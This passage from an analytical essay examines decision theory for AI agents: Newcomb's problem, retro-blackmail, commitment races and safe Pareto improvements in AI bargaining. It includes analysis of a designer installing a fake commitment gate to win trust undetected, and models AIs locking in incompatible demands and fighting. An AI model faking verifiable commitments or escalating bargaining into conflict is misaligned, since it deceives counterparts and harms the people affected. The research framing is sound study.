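To see why, suppose the plan included a fight, and consider the last town where it did. An unbound chain would have imitated a bound one until then, so the rival would have learned nothing and would still think a bound chain unlikely. The rival would therefore enter despite the plan, and the chain would have done better to leave the fight out. Adolph and Wolfstetter don't allow the chain to choose a plan at random, but note that random plans might preserve some of the value of commitment, as they do in Bagwell's game.

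A designer who builds a gate to win deals is like the chain that chooses its plan. If counterparts were certain that every advertised gate was real, they would ignore a bad report, and the designer could install a fake. Building the gate years before the deal moves the choice from the agent to the designer but doesn't change this reasoning.

The designer may have more to gain from faking a commitment than an unconstrained agent does. In the earlier example of an agent facing 100 decisions, trust was worth 10 points and a real gate lost the agent 15. A fake gate that everyone believed would gain the agent the 10 points without losing it the 15, even if the agent never cheated anyone. An unconstrained agent that fakes a representative for one exchange avoids only the loss from that one binding and gains whatever it can by cheating.

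A fake gate is also easier to expose, because the agent saves those 15 points only by acting as if it had no gate. In the example, a real gate would have blocked the agent's best action 30 times. If each of those actions had a 2% chance of exposing the fake, the chance of discovery would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. That risk deters the designer only if discovery comes early enough, or brings a large enough penalty, to outweigh the savings.

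A gate avoids Bagwell's problem when the designer had a reason to build it other than winning trust. Suppose the law requires a gate on every agent that handles medicines, and inspectors examine the gates before the agents go into service. A pharmacy meeting one of these agents has grounds to think that at least some of the gates are real, whatever their designers hoped to gain from pharmacies. It can then combine that belief with a fresh report, as in the example with 5 gated agents in 100. If the designer built the gate only to attract customers, the pharmacy has to ask why the designer didn't install a cheaper fake.

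## When others have predicted the agent before it binds itself

A pharmacy that reads a fresh report before trading can respond to a binding the agent made that morning. But other people act on a forecast without checking for later changes. The farmer who drove her plums to market instead of leaving them in the lane had guessed how the robot van would behave before its operator heard of her, so nothing the operator signed afterwards could change her decision.

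### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers study such cases through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A player faces a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1 million or nothing, and can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Earlier, a predictor that is right 99% of the time studied the player and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. The predictor has left by the time the player chooses.

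Players who leave the thousand average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Players who take both boxes average $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best causal effects. Taking the clear box can't empty the opaque one, so whatever the predictor did, taking both gets a player $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) describes a friend who can see into the opaque box and would always advise taking both. Defenders of CDT admit that players who follow this advice end up poorer, but say the predictor gave them worse options to begin with.

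According to *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026), philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem after 57 years. The problem doesn't require a very accurate predictor, because players who leave the $1,000 do better on average whenever accuracy exceeds 50.05%. At 90% accuracy, they average $900,000, while players who take it average $101,000.

The two camps agree that the agent should bind itself before the forecast if it can. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out in *Functional Decision Theory* that even a causal agent would bind itself to leave the $1,000 if it could do so before the predictor made its forecast. Binding would raise its average winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so the agent should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it. After the forecast, the same binding could only lose the agent $1,000, so the agent would refuse it even if it were free.

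### What a causal agent writes into itself

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider an agent that can rewrite its own code and is about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The payoffs are the same as in the parcel exchange. If the agent has not yet been copied, it can rewrite itself to send its parcel. The copy will then have the same rule, and each will get 2 points instead of 1, so a causal agent makes the change.

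If the agent first gets the chance to rewrite itself after the copying, it declines. It treats the copy's choice as fixed, and whatever that choice is, the agent gains a point by keeping its parcel. The copy reasons the same way, so each ends with 1 point. The agent wants the same thing whether the chance comes before or after the copying, and in either case rewriting would have brought each of them 2 points.

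A causal agent that doesn't know which problems it will meet can rewrite itself to choose as if its decisions affect any prediction that others make by examining it after the rewrite. It will still treat predictions based on its earlier code as fixed. Researchers call the rewritten agent Son of CDT, and Arbital's *Son of CDT* explains what it does in Newcomb's problem.

| What the predictor examined | What Son of CDT takes | Average with 99% accuracy |
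|---|---|---|
| The new agent | The opaque box only | $990,000 |
| The old agent, to work out what the new one would be like | Both boxes | $11,000 |

Son of CDT's choice depends on whether the predictor got its information from the agent before or after the agent rewrote itself. Suppose a predictor copies the agent's code on Monday, the agent rewrites itself as Son of CDT on Tuesday, and the predictor fills the box on Wednesday. Son of CDT still takes both boxes, even if the predictor foresaw every line of the new code. Any agents that Son of CDT builds will also use Tuesday as the cutoff.

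In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Nesov observed that the rewrite stops further losses but doesn't reverse past ones. A causal agent therefore has a reason to rewrite itself early, before more people obtain its old code.

### Retro-blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which the exception for old predictions is very expensive. A researcher who is good at predicting AI systems has a virus that would do $150 million of damage each to a rich AI agent and to the researcher. Only a payment of $100 million from the agent can stop the virus. The researcher doesn't want to suffer the damage, so they will release the virus only after becoming confident that the agent will pay.

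1. The researcher obtains the code with which the agent began its life.
2. The agent, which knows the whole situation, gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it will refuse to pay.
3. The researcher uses the original code to predict whether the agent took that chance and how it will respond to blackmail.
4. If the researcher expects payment, the virus goes out with a demand for $100 million.
5. The agent pays or suffers the damage.

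The rewrite would protect the agent. If the original code leads the agent to rewrite itself, the researcher can work this out and will leave the agent alone. But a causal agent declines to rewrite itself because it compares the following results, in millions of dollars.

| | The researcher expects refusal | The researcher expects payment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rewrites itself to refuse | 0 | −150 |
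| The agent doesn't rewrite itself | 0 | −100 |

The agent can't change its original code, so it treats the researcher's forecast as fixed. Rewriting itself to refuse would make no difference if the researcher already expects refusal, and would lose the agent an extra $50 million if the researcher expects payment. So the agent doesn't rewrite itself. The researcher foresees this reasoning, releases the virus and collects $100 million.

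If the researcher is accurate, an agent that rewrites itself always gets the 0 in the top row, and an agent that doesn't rewrite itself always gets the −100 in the bottom row. The causal agent gives weight to combinations that won't happen. If it were sure that the researcher expected payment, it might pay up to $49 million to stop someone from installing the protection.

Offering the rewrite earlier, even before the theft, wouldn't help, because the agent would expect a future blackmailer to study its original code, which it can no longer affect. But an agent that expects a blackmailer to steal its current code rewrites itself before the theft, so the thief finds a program that refuses to give in.

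Unlike the woman selling her car, the blackmailed agent has time to bind itself. Doing so would work, but the agent doesn't want to.

The agent would want to rewrite itself if the researcher were going to inspect its current code before deciding. Rewriting would then cause the researcher to hold back, and a causal agent takes such effects into account. An unconstrained agent with sound attestation could therefore escape retro-blackmail if the researcher looks at the evidence. But a researcher who wants the money has a reason not to look, which is one way a race to commit first can start.

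### Why it wouldn't build a better successor

Some people object that a causal agent doesn't have to preserve its own way of deciding. Its goal is money, and successors that honour every prediction, old or new, end up with more of it, so the agent should build one and hand over control.

But a causal agent chooses a successor as it chooses everything else, by the effects of the choice. Suppose its successor will face ten of Newcomb's opaque boxes. Predictors will fill five of them after examining the successor. Other predictors have already filled the remaining five, after examining the agent and working out what successor it would build.

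The builder wants a successor that leaves the thousand when it faces the five boxes whose predictors have not yet acted. Predictors have already filled or left empty the other five, so nothing the builder makes today can change their contents, and a successor that leaves the thousand each time will give up $5,000. The builder therefore adds an exception that has the successor take the thousand with those five. If their predictors are right 99% of the time, builders who include the exception average $55,000 from the five boxes, and builders who leave it out average $4.95 million. The builder includes the exception even if it knows these averages, just as a causal player takes both boxes while knowing that players who take only one are richer.

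The objection holds if the predictors learn of the successor before they act, because the choice of successor then affects what they do. The exception may also do no harm if nobody has the builder's old code, but an AI agent can't count on that. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli note in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) that others can copy or inspect an AI system's code or weights, so such a system is more likely than a person to meet someone who has studied it closely.

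Some defenders of CDT accept all this. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce think it can be rational to want one rule for future problems and another for those already under way. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather reserve the word "rational" for a rule that recommends its own use, but the blackmailer collects $100 million whichever use of the word is right.

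### Why a proof gate doesn't prevent this

Suppose the gate that Fallenstein and Soares describe counts only causal effects when it compares an action with the fallback, which is to do nothing. Once the virus is out, paying is worth −100 and doing nothing is worth −150. The suggester can easily prove that paying is at least as good as doing nothing, so the gate allows the payment. A blackmailer who has read the gate can be very confident of getting the money.

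The same gate fails in Newcomb's problem. If the fallback is to take only the opaque box, the suggester can prove that taking both is worth $1,000 more. An agent built with this gate will take both boxes, so the predictor will leave the opaque one empty.

A program that acts on proofs can also refuse blackmail, depending on what it tries to prove. Soares and Fallenstein describe one that considers the possible outcomes from best to worst (here 0, −100 and −150) and, for each, looks for a policy that provably leads to it. It finds no proof that paying leads to 0, because the researcher would blackmail a program that pays. It does find a proof that refusing leads to 0, because the researcher is predicting this same program and would foresee the refusal and not blackmail it. The program therefore refuses, without having to rewrite itself.

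This idealized program is impractical because it must determine whether a proof exists, which no real computer can always do, and because it can't take probabilities into account. The method can also give wrong answers about very simple programs. If a program always chooses "low", one can prove that it never chooses "medium". The statement "if it chooses medium, it gets the best outcome" is then true only because the program never chooses "medium", and the method may recommend "medium" as a result.

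Other decision rules also have weaknesses. An agent that follows evidential decision theory chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. In Newcomb's problem it leaves the thousand dollars, because doing so is good evidence that the opaque box is full, but Soares and Fallenstein show how to extort money from such an agent.

In their example, there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that will lose the agent $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million if asked. The researcher asks for the money in two cases: if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. An evidential agent that gets the request pays, because paying means there is no scandal. Its average loss is

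0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 million dollars.

An agent that refuses loses only 0.004 × 150 = 0.6 million on average. A causal agent refuses because paying can't prevent a scandal. So an agent following either standard rule gives in to at least one of the two blackmailers, and adding a gate to either rule would only make it clearer to the blackmailer which rule the agent follows.

### Choosing a policy instead of binding

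A policy is a plan for what to do after each thing the agent might observe. Most agents wait to see what has happened and then pick the best act. An agent can instead follow the policy it would have chosen beforehand, no matter what it sees. Researchers call such an agent "updateless".

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a problem from Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1 million. A causal agent would have no reason to pay once it was safely in the city, so it can't honestly promise to, and the driver usually leaves it behind. Its average loss is $990,000. An agent that would pay usually gets the lift, and its average loss is

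0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.

A selective agent could do nearly as well by putting $1,000 in escrow, but it may not find anyone in the desert to hold the money. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that binding takes foresight and resources, while an agent that follows a policy simply does what it would have bound itself to do.

Choosing a policy instead of a single act isn't enough to make an agent refuse the retro-blackmailer. Soares and Fallenstein explain that an updateless agent still pays if it counts only what its policy physically causes, because its policy today can't alter its original code. MacDermott and colleagues find a similar limit in their model. An agent that considers changing its decision rule instead of its act leaves the thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor's forecast depends on that rule. But it defects against an exact copy of itself,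 because changing its own rule doesn't physically change the copy's. To cooperate, it has to treat both rules as results of the same code and choose for both at once.

The retro-blackmailer's forecast is like the copy because it comes from the same original code as the agent. The table gives the results when the agent has no chance to show anyone that it has bound itself.

| How the agent decides | Blackmail based on its current code | Retro-blackmail |
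|---|---|---|
| By the effects of each act | Pays | Pays |
| As Son of CDT | Refuses | Pays |
| By the physical effects of whole policies | Refuses | Pays |
| By choosing a policy for every program that shares its code | Refuses | Refuses |

An unconstrained agent of the last kind needs no rewrite, escrow or gate to resist either blackmailer, but nobody can yet say exactly how to build one. Its designer would have to specify what else would be different if a program gave a different answer from the one it actually gives. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of this the main drawback of their theory.

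A good policy also helps only if the predictor can recognise it. Neal shows that a predictor could do fairly well by sorting people into categories and recording what each category usually does. He argues that a player should then take both boxes, because one person's choice can't change how similar people chose in the past. A counterpart that judges an AI agent by the record of the company that made it predicts in this way. A trustworthy policy won't make that counterpart expect better behaviour from the agent, but a binding the counterpart can check might.

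### When the predictor runs the agent's code

A predictor might instead simulate the agent in full. Neal argues that a causal agent should then leave the thousand, because it can't tell whether it is the real player or the simulation. If it is the simulation, leaving the thousand puts $1 million in the real player's box. If it is the real player, leaving the thousand loses it $1,000. With equal chances of being either, it gains an average of

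($1,000,000 − $1,000)/2 = $499,500.

Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a person this accurately. But he points out that a digital agent in an artificial environment is easy to copy, and that a faster computer could run the copy ahead of time and predict the agent perfectly.

The same reasoning could rescue a causal agent from retro-blackmail. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that it is the researcher's simulation, and it cares about the real agent's money in either case. If it is the simulation, rewriting itself saves the real agent at least $100 million. If it is the real agent, rewriting itself loses at most $50 million. On average, rewriting gains at least $25 million.

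A blackmailer could get around this. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, a post on updateless decision theory, points out that a predictor can give the simulation a different goal. An agent that wants paperclips might have a simulated twin that wants staplers, and the twin would have no reason to make sacrifices for the agent. The predictor might also run only a rough version of the agent, or prove what the agent's code will do without running it. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether a causal agent can reach the best advance policy by reasoning of this kind.

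### What an early gate adds

A gate built into the original code, with a criterion that forbids paying blackmailers, would stop retro-blackmail. The researcher would find the refusal in the stolen code, and there would be no earlier, ungated version to steal. A designer could get the same protection by building an unconstrained agent that refuses blackmail from the start, because the protection comes from what the code does and how early the designer wrote it.

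The gate itself helps by making the agent easier to predict. Suppose two agents would both leave the thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem. The predictor can read one agent's gate, so it is right about that agent 99% of the time. The other agent is opaque, and the predictor is right about it only 60% of the time. The gated agent averages $990,000 and the opaque one $600,000. This adds to the case for being provable from the start, because the gated agent benefits even when people made their forecasts before it knew they existed.

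Being easy to predict is a disadvantage if the agent would give in. In the retro-blackmail case, the researcher releases the virus only when confident that the agent will pay. An opaque agent that would pay may be safe because the researcher can't be sure that it would, but a gated agent whose criterion allows the payment is an easy target.

An early gate also can't help against someone who predicted the designer. Suppose the researcher studied the designer for years before the agent existed and has forecast what the gate will allow. A designer who follows CDT treats that forecast as fixed and concludes that forbidding payment can only turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. The designer therefore builds a gate that permits blackmail payments from the agent's first day. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes agents in this position as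 "born into" a problem that began before they could commit to anything.

The designer might forbid payment anyway, perhaps because the law requires it. A researcher who knew about the law would then expect refusal and keep the virus to themselves. But the designer can't gain this protection by giving the gate an earlier date, because the researcher's knowledge of the designer would predate that too.

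In ordinary trade, an agent can usually persuade its counterpart to take another look at it. Suppose a supplier studied a firm years ago and decided never to deal with any agent it might build. She will avoid the firm's gated agents as well as its unconstrained ones. If she agrees to inspect a binding before her next order, either kind of agent can change her mind, and the unconstrained one can write its binding after she agrees.

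## When both sides hurry to bind themselves

An unconstrained agent can wait for the supplier to agree because she isn't trying to bind herself first. If she were, she could use the delay to publish her own commitment, such as never to pay more than a certain price. The agent would then have to accept her price or lose the order.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that AI agents could end up racing to commit. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent threatens others when it expects them to give in, and gives in to credible threats unless it is worried about its reputation. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the other does, provided the other knows about the commitment before making its own. A commitment made on Monday has no influence on an agent that commits on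 Friday without having heard about it. So each agent has a reason to commit before it learns about the other, and perhaps before it has thought carefully.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. Suppose they must later share 100 computers, and the second AI can use only 50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, gives each AI 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for, gives the first AI about 67 and the second 33. If the first AI has bound itself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the second to the Nash solution, they demand 117 computers in total and go to war. They would have avoided war if both had bound themselves to the same solution.

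### Before the programs are fixed

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who want the same resource. Each commits to a program that decides what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails. The program can respond to information about the other side's program. Bargaining starts at time T, when both agents first know which single program the other has committed to. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If they lock in incompatible demands, each follows its plan for failure, which may be to walk away or fight.

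Before T, an agent can do three things at any moment:

- It can commit to restrictions on its program, or to one particular program.
- It can open or close a channel, such as a trusted server, through which it would learn what the other has committed to.
- It can prepare, by thinking longer or developing better ways to commit.

A commitment can be partial, restricting Alice's later choices without fixing her demand. She might delegate her remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, or publish a norm of impartial bargaining that others can audit.

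An agent that isn't ready to commit can protect itself by closing the channel through which it would learn of the other side's commitments. Suppose Alice has a good program in mind but can't yet prove she will use it. Bob gains by committing to a large demand in the meantime only if he expects her to hear about it and adjust. If she shows him that she isn't listening, he has less reason to commit. But Bob might close his channel too, and then both would commit without knowing what the other had done.

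A proof-gated agent accepts some restrictions long before T, while a selective agent can spend that time preparing. DiGiovanni's model assumes commitments are fully credible and neither side has private information, so its conflicts come from timing and incompatible demands, not from forged reports.

### Two demands for 60%

The 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Verifying a lock takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either sees what the other has done.

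Suppose the resource is worth 100 points, and a fight destroys it and does 20 points of damage to each side. An agent that hasn't locked in a demand gives way to one that has.

| | Counterpart locks in 60% | Counterpart stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Agent locks in 60% | −20, −20 | 60, 40 |
| Agent stays flexible | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

Suppose also that each AI finishes its successor at a random moment in the same ten days, and locks in 60% unless it has already verified the other's demand. They clash if they finish less than one verification delay apart. If the delay is *d* days, this happens with probability

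1 − (1 − *d*/10)².

When they don't clash, each side is equally likely to get 60 or 40 points, for an average of 50. A clash therefore leaves each side 70 points below that average.

| Verification delay | Probability of a clash | Average loss for each AI | Average payoff for each AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 50 |
| 1 hour | 0.8% | 0.6 | 49.4 |
| 1 day | 19% | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| 2 days | 36% | 25.2 | 24.8 |
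| 5 days | 75% | 52.5 | −2.5 |

Hurrying is as harmful as slow verification. If fear of coming second makes both AIs finish binding themselves within two days instead of ten, a one-day delay in verification leads to a clash 75% of the time instead of 19%.

A cautious agent might refuse to lock in a demand blind. If it thinks the other will lock in 60% with probability *q*, its average payoffs are

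locking in: 60 × (1 − *q*) − 20 × *q*

staying flexible: 50 × (1 − *q*) + 40 × *q*.

Locking in is better only if *q* is below one seventh, or about 14%. Larger demands make locking in more tempting. If both sides were considering a demand for 90%, an agent that stayed flexible might get only 10 points, so locking in would be better whenever *q* was below 57%.

Agents with accurate estimates of *q* would often hold back. But if each thinks the other has only a 10% chance of locking in 60%, both will lock it in and end up with −20. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni argues that researchers shouldn't assume bargaining AIs will avoid such mistakes by reaching a Nash equilibrium. An agent's record in small disputes may be a poor guide to what it will do in a large one, and its counterpart may have a reason not to find out more before committing.

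Aggressive bargaining can also bring gains on average, even when it often fails. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and specially built statistical agents in the same bargaining games. The statistical agents made aggressive proposals that others often rejected, but they still gained the most. The proposals were for trades, so the result is weak evidence about disputes where rejection leads to a fight.

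### How others can press an agent that waits

An agent has a reason not to look at another's commitment before making its own, because others can take advantage of an agent that looks. Suppose Alice has registered her program on a server. If Bob reads it before choosing his own, he can avoid a clash. But if Alice's program can detect that he read it, she has an incentive to make it demand more in that case, since someone who checks her demand is probably willing to adapt to it. If Bob expects that looking will raise her demand from 60% to 90%, he may prefer to commit without looking.

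A simple conditional commitment has the same weakness. Bob's program could demand 60% unless it verifies that Alice has locked in an incompatible demand, and accept less if she has. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that others could exploit such a program by making high demands. DiGiovanni adds that Alice could have her program demand more from any program that backs down.

Agents that reasoned identically could expect to choose compatible demands without seeing each other's. However, two agents can share a decision theory and still differ in their evidence or in how they model the dispute. An updateless agent can resist pressure by sticking to its advance plan whatever it learns about Alice's demand. But if Alice does the same, both are again choosing their demands before seeing each other's, as DiGiovanni explains in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision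 theory* (2023).

### Binding early or late

Suppose one agent has demanded 60% since it was built and another waits. A share *u* of their counterparts have locked in a demand for 60% whoever they face. The rest read the agent first, then give way if it has a fixed demand and demand 60% if it doesn't. The early agent averages 60 − 80*u* points. The agent that waits gets 40 points from everyone, so it does better when *u* exceeds one quarter.

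If the counterparts who read first demand 90% from an agent that waits, the early agent does better until *u* reaches about 45%.

| Share of counterparts locked into 60% | Agent bound early | Agent that waits, if readers demand 60% | Agent that waits, if readers demand 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52 | 40 | 13 |
| 25% | 40 | 40 | 17.5 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| 75% | 0 | 40 | 32.5 |

The designer of the early agent has to choose without knowing *u*, and *u* rises as more designers make the same choice. The rule may also turn out to be poor. A designer who chose the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule years ago didn't know the agent would meet one bound to the Nash rule.

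A proof gate gives an agent this advantage only if its criterion commits the agent to a specific demand. An agent whose gate only stops it from breaking agreements still has to negotiate their terms, and counterparts can bargain as hard with it as with an unconstrained agent.

Two sides can find it easier to commit together while they don't yet know which terms favour them. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that today's developers may find agreement easier than their better-informed successors will. Suppose one arrangement would give the first developer's AI 60 points and the second's 40, and another would give the reverse. Developers who can't tell which arrangement is which expect 50 from either and mainly want to avoid a fight. Once the AIs know which arrangement favours them, each has a reason to hold out for it.

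Torges also points out that when one developer is clearly ahead, the other can see what it has chosen and adapt. In a close race, both may commit before either can see the other's choice.

### Conditional commitments that resist pressure

A flexible agent can discourage large demands by sometimes refusing them. Suppose it thinks an equal split is fair but the counterpart demands 60%. If the agent accepts with probability *a* and fights otherwise, the counterpart averages

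60 × *a* − 20 × (1 − *a*).

This is less than 50 if *a* is below 87.5%, in which case a counterpart that knows this policy would do better to accept an equal split. To discourage a demand for 90%, the agent has to accept less than 64% of the time.

The policy can't influence a counterpart that has locked in its demand without looking at the policy. Against a fixed demand for 60%, an agent that accepts 87.5% of the time averages 32.5 points, less than the 40 it would get by always accepting. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni objects that an agent that refuses to adapt to its counterpart can't be confident that the counterpart will adapt to it.

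Conditional commitments can also prevent conflicts that come from secrecy. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the other country could attack. The first country could use a device that discloses the information only if the other country's device commits that country to the agreed terms. The paper proves that such devices can support efficient outcomes in equilibrium. As with the commitment folk theorem, the countries still have to settle on one of these outcomes. The result also assumes that they submit their devices simultaneously.

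### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. It doesn't require them to agree on what is fair. For example, two countries about to fight over territory could instead hold a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

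*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) constructs safe Pareto improvements from programs that can renegotiate. In one example, two AI assistants must choose a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 points to one side and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both sides get 0. Renegotiation programs can make the same demands as before, but if the demands clash and both programs propose the third slot, the meeting takes place in that slot.

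In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni explains that renegotiating differs from backing down because a renegotiation program changes its behaviour only if the counterpart would have made the same demand of an ordinary program. A counterpart that raises its demand to exploit this change therefore does not benefit from it.

The two sides could still disagree about the fallback. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. The programs then choose an outcome in both sets. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, each side is willing to accept enough outcomes to guarantee each side at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that is 1 point each.

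In the 60% dispute the guarantee is 0 points, because giving the whole resource to one side is also efficient. The guarantee would save each agent the 20 points of damage from fighting but wouldn't give it a share of the resource. With a one-day verification delay, the average loss would fall from 13.3 points to 9.5.

A more generous fallback could encourage higher demands. If agents that clashed got 40 points each, locking in 60% would never be worse than staying flexible. Even with a fallback of 0, an agent would lock in 60% whenever it thought the chance of the other doing the same was below 20%, rather than below 14%. A counterpart may therefore refuse to take part unless it can check that the fallback hasn't raised the agent's demand.

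### What the guarantee assumes

To check this, the counterpart has to verify what the agent would have demanded if the counterpart had refused to renegotiate. In a program game, it can read this in the code. But the agent may have written a higher demand into the code because it expected a fallback to be available, and the counterpart can't tell this from the code alone.

The results of DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that both sides commit simultaneously, so neither can influence the other by going first. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, unpublished work suggests that the main argument may not need this assumption, but the Center's researchers still have to check. Each side must also believe that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The agenda also identifies a flaw in the published program. The program offers its fallback even to counterparts that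 bargain more aggressively, so they have little to lose by being aggressive. Making the offer conditional appears to solve this, but the researchers haven't confirmed it formally.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) propose that both sides instead make a joint agreement before they play. It works as follows in the 60% dispute.

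1. The agents agree never to fight. Each will secretly choose a token marked "60%" or "flexible", and then both will reveal their tokens.
2. If the tokens don't clash, the agents divide the resource as in the earlier table.
3. If both choose "60%", they share the resource equally but pay 140 points to an outside buyer, which leaves each with −20.
4. Before choosing tokens, they sell the buyer the right to that payment and share the price.

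The tokens have the same payoffs as real demands, so the agents should choose them the same way. A buyer who thinks a clash is 5% likely would pay up to 7 points. At that price each agent gains 3.5 points whatever happens, provided the agents can afford the 140-point payment.

This works only if the agents have made no other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by first committing to choices that make a clash more likely. A demand built into an agent years earlier could cause the same problem if its designer expected such a sale.

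The order of commitments also matters for surrogate goals, another kind of safe Pareto improvement. An agent gives its successor a new goal meant to attract threats. For example, it might make the successor care slightly more about a worthless statue than about the agent's data centre. Blackmailers would then threaten the statue, and if they destroyed it, the agent would lose nothing it originally cared about. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that this arguably works only if the agent adopts the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. If the agent set its demands first, knowing that only the statue would be at risk, it would have less reason to keep them moderate than a successor that cares about the statue.

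### When going first helps

Going first brings no advantage in the parcel exchange if the terms are fixed. Two traders who submit the proof-seeking program DupocBot get 2 points each, whoever submits first. Their commitments are compatible even if neither has seen what the other has done. A verification delay may postpone the exchange, but it doesn't cause a conflict.

DiGiovanni (2023) calls such cases collective action problems, because both sides want the same outcome and conditional commitments let them reach it. In a bargaining problem, each side prefers a different efficient outcome, and greater intelligence doesn't guarantee they will choose the same one.

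In a commitment race, being able to prove a commitment early therefore helps only when the sides are dividing something. Even then, it helps only if the commitment fixes a demand, counterparts learn of it before they commit, and few of them have already locked in conflicting demands. Ordinary trade also involves some bargaining. If the terms of the parcel exchange are open, a trader that commits first might get 2.5 points and leave the other with 1. But a counterpart with other trading partners can refuse such terms, so a trader gains less by committing first than it would in a dispute over a unique resource.

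An agent has a stronger reason to adopt safeguards early than to fix a demand early. Before it knows whom it will face, it can adopt a surrogate goal or commit to renegotiate after a clash. These partial commitments don't require proofs for the rest of its actions, so an unconstrained agent can make them as early as a proof-gated one. The agent could also escrow a rule for calculating its demands before any fallback was available. A counterpart could then check that the fallback hadn't raised the agent's demand, though the agent couldn't correct mistakes in the rule later.
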